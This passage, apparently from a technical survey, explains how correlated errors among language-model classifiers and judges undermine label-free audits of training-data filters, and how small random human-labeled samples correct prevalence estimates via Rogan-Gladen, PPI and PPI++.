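But the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If similar models all fail an item because of a flaw they share, the item looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added more varied models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of item differences can explain any pattern of joint errors. In the Hugging Face data, models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect developer and model family more than skill in particular subjects. The team takes this as evidence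 that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

The 60 shared errors in the table stay hidden from an audit whether they come from hard documents or related classifiers, but the cause affects the remedy. A less closely related checker could help if the classifiers are related, but not if the documents are hard.

Models make some of the same mistakes because they define a label differently from the people who set the correct answers. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases for hate speech. All four were wrong on 26 cases, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the models applied a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark's, and their labels would be correct under that definition. Most of these cases were abuse of individuals, which the models counted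 as hate speech.

But stating the definition does not always help. Wang and Song also compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations often described these statements as personal dislike. The gap remained when the prompt included the benchmark's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

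Human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which might also explain some of the errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found. In grading learners' essays, people gave 36% of their grades in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language-model judges each gave at most about 4%. However, the researchers did not test this explanation, and the Decider graded the essays about as accurately as a human rater.

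Models sometimes follow human labeling conventions. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, six people labeled 1,150 web documents by subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level. Each of them agreed more with two large language models than with the other people. On categories like these, the models' labels may be close to a typical person's, although high average agreement can hide shared errors on rare types of page.

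### Comparisons of data filters

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions or judge text. Training-data filters are usually much smaller and run on messier pages, so their error correlations could be higher or lower. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, studied a task closer to filtering, in which language models label political texts. When at least one of two models mislabeled a text, the other also mislabeled it an average of 52% of the time in one comparison and 63% in another. If two equally accurate models made independent errors, each would have to mislabel more than two thirds of the texts to reach 52%.

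Direct comparisons of filters mostly measure which documents they select. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. Together they rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but they agreed on only 10.1% of those. This is still more than chance would give, since the two classifiers selected 8% and 11% of the text in a related test, and independent choices at those rates would agree on about 5% of the combined selections. The classifiers also measure different things, since one scores educational value and the other scores similarity to its reference examples.

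Toxicity classifiers can overlap much more. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and a fastText classifier flagged 77%. The fastText classifier and profanity-check agreed much less with each other.

Neither comparison used human labels, so neither measures how correlated the filters' errors are. Both also count only documents that at least one filter selected or flagged. This excludes documents that both filters missed, such as a good page that two quality filters reject or an abusive page that two toxicity filters pass, and those matter most to an audit. Two filters can therefore overlap very little in what they select or flag and still miss many of the same documents.

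## Can agreement among classifiers replace human labels?

Classifier votes are much cheaper than human labels, but using them as a replacement requires an assumption about how the classifiers' errors are related, and an auditor who has only the votes cannot check that assumption. This applies both to treating agreement among several classifiers as the truth and to statistical methods that estimate, from the votes alone, how much the classifiers missed.

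### The effective number of judges

Averaging many votes reduces random error, but less so if the voters tend to be wrong on the same items. Suppose that *k* judges have the same error rate and that every pair of them has the same error correlation, *ρ*. If *v* is the variance of one judge's error, the variance of the panel's average error is

(*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

The average of *n* independent judges would have a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

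*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of independent judges ranges from *k*, when the errors of *k* judges are uncorrelated, down to one, when they are perfectly correlated. At any correlation *ρ* in between, adding judges brings this number closer to 1/*ρ* but never past it. The filter and checker in the earlier table had an error correlation of 0.56, so together they are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges. A thousand classifiers with the same pairwise correlation would be equivalent to only 1.8.

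### Panels of language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. In two of the three main datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each dataset had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli took the most common human label as correct.

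On the first dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6, and five judges already provide 1.96. On the other two datasets, the panel was worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93.

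All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. As a result, unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Unanimous verdicts would be less reliable in filters with only two labels, because judges who are all wrong would always choose the same label.

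On the first dataset, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time on the first dataset.

Better ways of combining the votes did little to close this 22-point gap. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised accuracy only to 72.2%, even though the weights came from items with known answers. Across four datasets, the best result from a stable method closed 10.5% of the gap. A method that weights judges by their error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, but did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset.

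The size of the gap depends on how the simulation handles hard items. Kohli's simulation sorts items into three levels of difficulty. Using ten levels explains more of the gap but leaves most of it. Some of the errors are also debatable, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were in the third of the data on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

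Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the models. This comparison favors people in two ways. The ten labels were drawn at random from each item's 100 labels, rather than taken from the same ten people throughout, so one person's habits could not create a correlation across items. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Labels from a fixed panel of ten annotators could be worth fewer independent ones than Kohli estimates.

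*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower error correlation, 0.21, among ten judges on RewardBench. The judges were five small open models, each run with two prompts, and together they were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were far more accurate, averaging 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

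Adding five small, weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

A panel with a higher effective number of judges can make worse decisions, because the formula does not account for accuracy. For example, coin flips carry no information about the documents, but their errors are uncorrelated with those of other judges. Adding three coin flips to a panel of three judges with an error correlation of 0.56 lowers the average correlation to 0.11 and raises the effective number from 1.4 to 3.8. An auditor who chooses a panel for its diversity therefore also needs reference labels to measure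 its accuracy.

Correlated votes can also make an evaluation look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 RewardBench items and compared a significance test that treated every vote as independent with one that treated each item as a single observation. For one category of questions, 28% of the sets showed a significant difference under the first test but not the second.

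### Estimating what two classifiers both missed

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the method's use in software inspection, where each inspector's list of defects serves as a catch.

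Two classifiers can play the same role. If they catch *n*₁ and *n*₂ harmful documents and *m* documents are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied a slightly adjusted version of the formula to a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets, a classifier based on meaning flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. Together, the two methods found 75 markets. The formula gives a total of about 91, so about 16 were apparently on neither list.

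In the running example, the filter catches 160,000 of the 200,000 harmful documents. Suppose a second classifier also catches 160,000. If their errors are independent, the second catches 80% of what the first caught, so 128,000 documents are on both lists. The formula gives 160,000 × 160,000/128,000 = 200,000, which is correct. Together the classifiers found 192,000 different documents, so the auditor infers that both missed the other 8,000.

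Now suppose the second classifier catches only 8,000 of the 40,000 documents the first missed. The overlap is then 152,000, and the estimated total falls to about 168,400. The classifiers have found 168,000 documents between them, so the auditor infers that about 420 were missed by both, when the actual number is 32,000. The table adds a case in between.

| Correlation between misses | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
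|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128,000 | 192,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 144,000 | 176,000 | 1,778 | 24,000 |
| 0.75 | 152,000 | 168,000 | 421 | 32,000 |

As the number of shared misses rises, the estimate of them falls. The method assumes a large overlap means that both classifiers have found nearly everything, but the overlap is also large when both find the same easy documents. Two independent classifiers that each catch 95% of about 168,400 harmful documents would be expected to have an overlap of 152,000, and one cannot tell that situation from the real one using the counts alone.

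Adding more classifiers helps only partly. With three classifiers, a statistician can allow for dependence between each pair, but still has to assume something about how all three interact. The data cannot test this assumption, and an estimate that is wrong because the assumption is false looks the same as a sound one (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*).

The calculation above also assumes that someone has removed the false positives from both lists. The filter flags 454,000 documents, of which only 160,000 are harmful. If the second classifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent, about 136,800 documents appear on both lists when the false positives are left in, and the formula estimates 1.5 million harmful documents instead of 200,000. Capture–recapture therefore needs people to check what the classifiers flag, even when the independence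 assumption holds.

### Models with a hidden true label

A more general approach, the latent-class model, uses all the votes, including false positives. It treats the true label of each document as a hidden variable and estimates it together with every classifier's error rates. The best-known version, from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent of one another among harmful documents and also among harmless ones.

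Suppose that three classifiers have sensitivities *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ and false positive rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, and that the prevalence is *π*. The share of documents that all three flag is then

*π* *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − *π*) *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃.

Similar equations hold for the other seven combinations of votes. Because the eight shares add up to 1, only seven of the equations are independent. That is just enough to solve for the seven unknowns if the classifiers also do better than chance. In practice, a program might start with the majority vote as a provisional label. It estimates each classifier's error rates against those labels, uses the rates to revise the labels, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

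The procedure can go wrong when the classifiers' errors are related. Suppose that three classifiers all miss the same 40,000 harmful documents, catch the other 160,000 and raise false alarms independently. If the program assumes that all errors are independent, its best explanation will be close to one in which the missed documents are harmless. It would report a prevalence of about 1.6% and a sensitivity near 100%, the same wrong figures that reference labels with these misses gave earlier. It would also classify the 40,000 missed documents as harmless with high confidence, because all three classifiers agree on them.

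The problem also occurs in real panels. On Kohli's first dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the majority on the dataset about explanations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the method's estimated error rates to calculate an upper limit on how often two language models accept the same false claim. On a set of movie reviews, the true rate exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

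An obvious remedy is to drop the independence assumption, but then the votes reveal nothing about prevalence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this with a short argument. Let *p*(*y*) be the observed share of documents with a particular combination of votes *y*. Suppose that this combination is equally common among harmful and harmless documents. Then

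*π* *p*(*y*) + (1 − *π*) *p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)

for any prevalence *π* from 0 to 1, so every prevalence fits the data perfectly. More documents do not help. Without further assumptions, any procedure whose intervals contain the true prevalence at least 95% of the time must return the useless interval from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

The proof relies on the extreme possibility that the votes are unrelated to harm. Few auditors would believe this of a working classifier, but their reason for rejecting it must come from something other than the votes, as must support for any more precise claim about accuracy. Assuming that harmful documents get at least as many flags on average as harmless ones is also not enough, because the averages could still be equal.

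Outside evidence about accuracy does narrow the range. If a classifier's sensitivity is at least *a*, its false positive rate is at most *f*, and it flags a share *w* of all documents, the prevalence must lie between

(*w* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) and *w*/*a*,

or between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range. The filter in the running example flags 4.54% of the corpus. An auditor who knows that it catches at least 80% of harmful documents and flags at most 3% of harmless ones can conclude that the prevalence is between 1.6% and 5.7%. The true value is 2%. The limits hold however the classifier's errors relate to those of other models.

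Using several classifiers can tighten such limits if the auditor has accuracy figures for each one and records which ones flagged each document. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer did this with toxicity labels from three language models, the range was about half as wide as when they used only the number of flags. The accuracy figures still have to come from reference labels.

Those labels must not share the panel's errors. Some methods measure a panel's shared error against a trusted reference set. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that these methods give wrong answers without warning if the people or models that built the set share the panel's biases. The paper proposes a way to measure this contamination that assumes a single factor accounts for all the shared error, but every real panel it examined failed a preliminary test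 of that assumption.

### Removing whatever any detector flags

A developer who only wants a cleaner dataset can avoid weighing votes by removing every item that at least one detector flags. Under this rule, called union filtering, a harmful item stays in the dataset only if every detector misses it. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used the rule in *MONET* to build a dataset of 103.8 million images for training image generators. They ran three detectors for sexual and other unsafe images and removed 1.19 million images that at least one had flagged.

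In the running example, adding the second classifier cuts the number of remaining harmful documents from 40,000 to 8,000 in the first row of the table above, but only to 32,000 in the last. Union filtering never lets through more harmful documents than a single filter, but how many more it catches depends on how correlated the classifiers' errors are.

Flagging every document that either classifier flags produces more false positives. If the two classifiers each flag 3% of harmless documents and do so independently, together they flag 5.9%, or about 579,000 documents instead of 294,000. Aubin and colleagues accepted this tradeoff. Some of the images near one detector's cutoff were paintings and sculptures of nudes, and many of the images another detector rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe.

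Union filtering also gives no estimate of how much harmful content remains. Running the three detectors again would find nothing, as with a single filter. Aubin and colleagues instead took a small set of unsafe images, used a separate image model to find the 100 most similar images in the dataset, and looked at them. They found no further harmful content. This is some evidence that the filters caught images like the examples, but the search could easily miss other kinds of harmful images. The 100 images were also not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the filters' miss rate.

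### What an auditor can detect without labels

Contradictory votes can prove that some errors exist. Gorbett and colleagues asked language models about pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and a researcher can count it without knowing which claim is true. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

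The team tested 15 open models and adjusted for their tendency to answer yes. Contradictions revealed 78% of the shared errors on short factual statements, but only 30% to 45% on three datasets with longer texts. In many of the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. These answers are consistent, so they look the same as correct ones. The votes therefore give no useful upper limit on shared errors, because they cannot rule out that everything the models agree on is false.

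The method would probably find little in a typical training-data filter. Such a filter gives each document a single probability of being harmful, which also determines the probability that it is harmless, so the filter cannot label the same document both harmful and harmless. Large raters that answer questions in words are better candidates, if someone can write pairs of questions where the correct answer to exactly one is yes.

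The correlation among votes is not a reliable warning sign either. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in which judges that strongly favored answers in one position, first or second, caused a growing share of the wrong majorities. As the panel's decisions became less reliable, the correlation among its votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel appear to be worth 6.0 judges instead of 3.4.

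Some biases are detectable without labels if the auditor controls what the judge sees. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers. In their model, the probability that a judge prefers answer *a*, shown first, to answer *b* is

σ(*q*ₐ − *q*_b + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*_b) + *h*),

where *q* is an answer's true quality, *x* is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, *c* is the judge's bias toward wordy answers, *h* is its bias toward whichever answer comes first, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Showing each pair in both orders reveals *h*, because the answers stay the same and only their positions change.

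Verdicts alone, however, cannot reveal a judge's bias toward wordy answers. A judge that overrates wordy answers by one unit gives the same verdicts as an unbiased judge would if those answers really were one unit better. Xu and colleagues confirmed that collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about which explanation was right. A program that claims to remove the bias from such data relies on an assumption, usually that wordiness and quality are unrelated.

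Assuming that wordiness is irrelevant to quality can do harm. In sets where the team had made wordiness irrelevant, correcting for it raised the share of the five best answers found by five inexpensive judges by 20 to 32 percentage points. But on a set of news summaries where people did prefer longer ones, a similar correction for length reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

One solution is to show the judge the same content in a terse and a wordy version. Since the two are equally good, any preference that remains after allowing for the order in which they are shown must be bias. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment with web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia applies the same logic to filters. But the test works only if the two versions are equally good. Xu and colleagues ensured this by adding phrases with no content, but for ordinary documents someone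 has to judge whether a rewrite has improved the text. The test also measures bias only on the features that the auditor thought to vary.

The other solution is to use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more comparisons, the correction never passed this check in the test sets where wordiness was a sign of quality. In sets where wordiness was irrelevant, it passed only 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% with 40.

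## How does a small human-labeled sample correct the estimate?

An auditor can have people label a small random sample of the corpus and treat their labels as the reference. Comparing these labels with the classifier's output on the same documents shows how often the classifier is wrong and in which direction, which classifier votes alone cannot show. The auditor can then use the differences to correct the classifier's estimate for the whole corpus.

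Researchers often collect suitable labels but don't use them to correct their estimates. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers to sort text. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors. The paper also used 448,000 comments from news sites to show why high accuracy is not enough. Perspective API's toxicity labels matched the human ones 92% of the time, but it wrongly labeled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the analysis used Perspective's labels, but not when it used the human labels.

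### Inverting the error rates

In symbols, the earlier formula for the share of documents that a filter flags is *w* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. Even in a corpus with no harmful documents, the filter would flag a share *f*. Each percentage point of prevalence then adds *s* − *f* points to the flagged share. Solving for *π* gives

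*π* = (*w* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on correcting prevalence estimates for errors in a screening test. In the running example, it gives (0.0454 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 2%, the true prevalence.

The auditor has to estimate the two error rates from a labeled sample. A random sample of 2,000 documents would contain 40 harmful ones on average, of which the filter would flag 32, and 1,960 harmless ones, of which it would flag about 59. These counts would give the correct estimate of 2%, but a real sample will differ from them by chance. If the filter happened to flag 3.5% of the harmless documents in the sample instead of 3%, the estimate would fall from 2% to 1.4%. If the measured sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 2% to 2.3%. An error in the false positive rate matters more because nearly all the documents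 are harmless.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both rates. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin for a very large corpus is

1.96 × √((1 − *π*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *π*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁) / (*s* − *f*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful documents in the labeled sample. In the example, the margin is ±1.01 percentage points. An auditor who ignored the filter and simply counted the harmful documents among the 2,000 would have a margin of only ±0.61 points.

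The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore removes the bias but can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is worth using. If half the items are positive and the classifier is equally accurate on positive and negative items, its accuracy must exceed about 85% for the correction to give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. By the same formula, its accuracy would have to exceed 98% if only 2% of the items were positive.

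### Adding the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that does not require separate error rates. Let *y*ᵢ be the reference label of document *i*, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let *ŷ*ᵢ be the classifier's output on the same scale. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the prevalence as

*w* + the mean of (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) over the labeled sample.

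The difference *y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful document that the filter missed, −1 for a harmless one that it flagged, and 0 where the filter was right. On average, a sample of 2,000 documents contains 8 misses and 58.8 false positives, so the mean difference is (8 − 58.8)/2,000, or −2.54%. Adding this to the flagged share of 4.54% gives a corrected estimate of 2%.

PPI is unbiased, which means that its estimates average out to the true value over many possible samples. To see why, consider one document drawn at random. The expected value of its reference label is *π*, and the expected value of the classifier's output is *w*. The expected difference is therefore *π* − *w*, and

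*w* + (*π* − *w*) = *π*.

This argument holds however accurate the classifier is. If the classifier flags nothing, the flagged share is zero and the correction is the share of harmful documents in the sample. If 2% of the corpus is harmful and the classifier is wrong about every document, it flags 98% of the corpus, and the average correction of −96 points brings the estimate back to 2%.

The method also works when classifiers share blind spots, because the sample is drawn at random, regardless of which documents classifiers tend to get wrong. Every document in the corpus has a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection, so human readers see, on average, 8 of the 40,000 harmful documents that the filter missed, no matter how many other models would also have missed them.

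If a model with the filter's blind spot, instead of people, labeled the sample, it would label those 8 documents harmless, and the corrected estimate would again be 1.6%.

### Why plain PPI can be worse than ignoring the classifier

The 95% margin for PPI is

1.96 × √(Var(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)/*n* + Var(*ŷ*ᵢ)/*N*),

where *n* is the number of labeled documents, *N* is the number that only the classifier has labeled, and Var is the variance. With nearly 10 million documents in the second group, the second term is negligible. The margin in the example is ±0.79 points, again wider than the ±0.61 from the labels alone.

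The false positives cause the extra noise. The labels-only estimate depends on a count of about 40 harmful documents, which typically varies by about 6 by chance. PPI depends on the difference between about 8 misses and 59 false positives, which typically varies by about 8.

One can also write the PPI estimate as

*ȳ* + (*w* − *w*ₙ),

where *ȳ* is the share of harmful documents in the labeled sample and *w*ₙ is the share of that sample that the filter flags. In this form, PPI starts from the human labels and adjusts them if the sample happens to contain too many or too few flagged documents. The idea is sound, but the adjustment can be too large. Suppose that the filter flags 105 documents in the sample instead of the expected 91. Flagged documents are harmful 35% of the time and unflagged ones 0.4% of the time, so 14 extra flagged documents bring about 5 extra harmful ones. The sample would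 then have about 45 harmful documents, or 2.25%. Plain PPI subtracts all 14 from the count instead of 5, and arrives at 1.54%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the adjustment a weight *λ*:

*ȳ* + *λ*(*w* − *w*ₙ).

A weight of 0 ignores the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The choice of weight, which they call power tuning, depends on how closely the classifier's output follows the reference labels. The weight with the smallest variance is

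*λ* = Cov(*y*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*ŷ*ᵢ)),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. In the example, *λ* is 0.0151/0.0433, or about 0.35. When there are only two labels and the corpus is much larger than the sample, this weight equals the harmful share of flagged documents minus the harmful share of unflagged ones. In the unlucky sample above, the tuned method therefore subtracts about 5 documents from the count and returns to 2%. Its margin is ±0.52 points.

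| Method, with 2,000 random labels | Average estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2% | ±0.61 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 2% | ±1.01 |
| Plain PPI | 2% | ±0.79 |
| PPI++ (weight 0.35) | 2% | ±0.52 |

In a large corpus, plain PPI is more precise than the labels alone only if the best weight is above one half. The filter in the example would reach that point if its false positive rate fell from 3% to about 1.6% and its sensitivity stayed the same. The best weight can also be negative. A filter that was wrong about every document would get a weight close to −1 and an almost exact estimate, because reversing its output would give every true label.

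Tuning shrinks the weight when a classifier is useless. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) applies PPI to a related problem, estimating an average for items with given characteristics. In a simulation with 500 labeled items, 10,000 unlabeled ones and uninformative predictions, the typical error was 0.32 for the labels alone and 0.49 for PPI at full weight. Tuning reduced the average weight to 0.08 and the error to 0.31.

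An auditor normally has to estimate the weight from the labeled sample. The prevalence estimate is exactly unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, but only approximately unbiased when the weight depends on the same labels. The guarantee that tuning the weight never does worse than using the labels alone also holds only for large samples.

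A single weight also ignores differences between kinds of text. A filter might recognize pornography reliably but hate speech in dialect poorly. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that under a single weight, useful and misleading predictions can partly cancel out, and proposes using only the predictions likely to help.

### What the correction assumes

PPI makes no assumption about the classifier's accuracy, but it requires people to label documents drawn at random with known probabilities. Labeling only flagged documents does not meet this condition, because unflagged documents have no chance of selection.

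An auditor can give some documents a higher chance of being sampled, such as those likely to be harmful, and correct for this by weighting the results. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) discusses a social media company that labels comments only from certain accounts, such as those with many followers. The paper shows how to estimate the rate of problematic comments on the whole platform when the chance of labeling depends only on recorded features and is above zero for every comment. If the company never labels comments from small accounts, the second condition fails, and weighting cannot make up for the missing labels.

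Most work on PPI for AI evaluation also assumes that earlier labels do not influence which items people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An auditor who uses earlier labels to choose the next documents needs a version of PPI designed for that.

The developer must also run the same version of the classifier on the labeled sample and the corpus, with the same prompt, cutoff and text length. Suppose the developer improves the classifier so that its false positive rate drops from 3% to 2%, then reruns it on the corpus but not on the labeled sample. The flagged share falls to 3.56%, and the old correction of −2.54 points gives an estimate of about 1%, half the true prevalence. The human labels remain valid, so the developer only has to run the new classifier on the same 2,000 documents.

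Those 2,000 documents must not be in the filter's training data. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new text, so the average error in the sample would be too small a correction for the rest of the corpus. Developers with few human labels may be tempted to use them for both training and correction.

The method treats the reference labels as correct. If the human readers also mistake some harmful documents for harmless ones, the corrected estimate will be too low, and a larger sample will not help.

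### Older forms of the same idea

The formula for plain PPI is much older than its name. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator. The closely related regression estimator multiplies the adjustment by an estimated slope, much as PPI++ does with its weight.

Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, trace the approach to work on double sampling by Neyman in 1938 and Bose in 1943. In double sampling, a surveyor takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small part of it, then uses the relationship between the two to improve the estimate. In a data audit, the cheap measurement is the classifier's output and the expensive one is a person's judgment. Salerno and colleagues think the main difference today is the source of the cheap measurement, which is often a model whose training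 data and inner workings the user cannot examine.

This is also a missing-data problem, because all but 2,000 of the 10 million documents lack a reference label. In the 1990s, James Robins and colleagues developed a family of methods that fill in missing values with predictions, then correct the predictions using the known values, each weighted by one divided by its chance of being observed. Zou and colleagues show that PPI belongs to this family. PPI is usually not the most precise member, because the most precise one needs a perfect prediction of the average label for each kind of document, but it is easy to compute and works with any classifier.

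Design-based supervised learning, a method for social scientists who analyze large collections of text, makes the link to missing data explicit. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace the label of each document with

*g*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ),

where *g*ᵢ is a predicted label, *R*ᵢ is 1 if a person has labeled the document and 0 otherwise, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that a person would label it. An unlabeled document simply keeps its prediction. In the running example, *q*ᵢ is 1/5,000. If *g*ᵢ is the filter's output, a missed harmful document in the labeled sample gets the value 5,000, and a wrongly flagged harmless one gets −4,999. These values make no sense for a single document, but their average over the corpus is exactly the PPI estimate. Each labeled document stands in for 5,000 others, so the 8 misses in an average sample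 represent all 40,000.

Egami and colleagues train another model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other features of the document, rather than using the language model's label directly as the prediction. To keep a document's own human label from influencing its prediction, they split the documents into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups. Valid results in large samples require only that the researcher knows every *q*ᵢ and that none is close to zero.

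Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression, not just to estimate a single average, for instance to test whether harmful text is more common in one group of documents than in another. A filter's errors often vary between such groups, as they did in the Perspective example, so correcting only the overall average would leave the comparison biased. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, and their correction restored the intended 95% rate.

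An unbiased correction can still make an individual estimate worse. Salerno and colleagues estimated voter turnout by race in Florida. They predicted race from surnames and used the true race of 20% of voters to correct the predictions. PPI cut the error for white voters from 0.96 percentage points to 0.02 and reduced it for three other groups, but the error for Black voters rose from 0.10 to 0.18 points. The surname method was already nearly right for Black voters, and the correction added some sampling noise.

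### Choosing between the corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which covers evaluations where a language model judges answers and people label a random subset. The same mathematics applies to a filter. They prove that with two possible labels and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any standard estimator that uses only the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Plain PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise unless the judge is perfect.

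Two other methods tie with PPI++ in this ranking. One is maximum likelihood, which finds the prevalence and error rates that best explain all the data. The other is based on the efficient influence function and has a simple form when a filter gives only two labels. The auditor finds the harmful share of the flagged documents in the sample and multiplies it by the number of flagged documents in the corpus, then does the same for the unflagged documents and adds the two results. In the example, 35.2% of 454,000 plus 0.42% of 9,546,000 gives about 200,000 harmful documents.

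The team then simulated evaluations with 2,000 items, 20 to 200 of them labeled by people. The judges' sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80%, as did their specificity (the share of negative items they label correctly). When the two were equal, intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When both were 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++, because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero.

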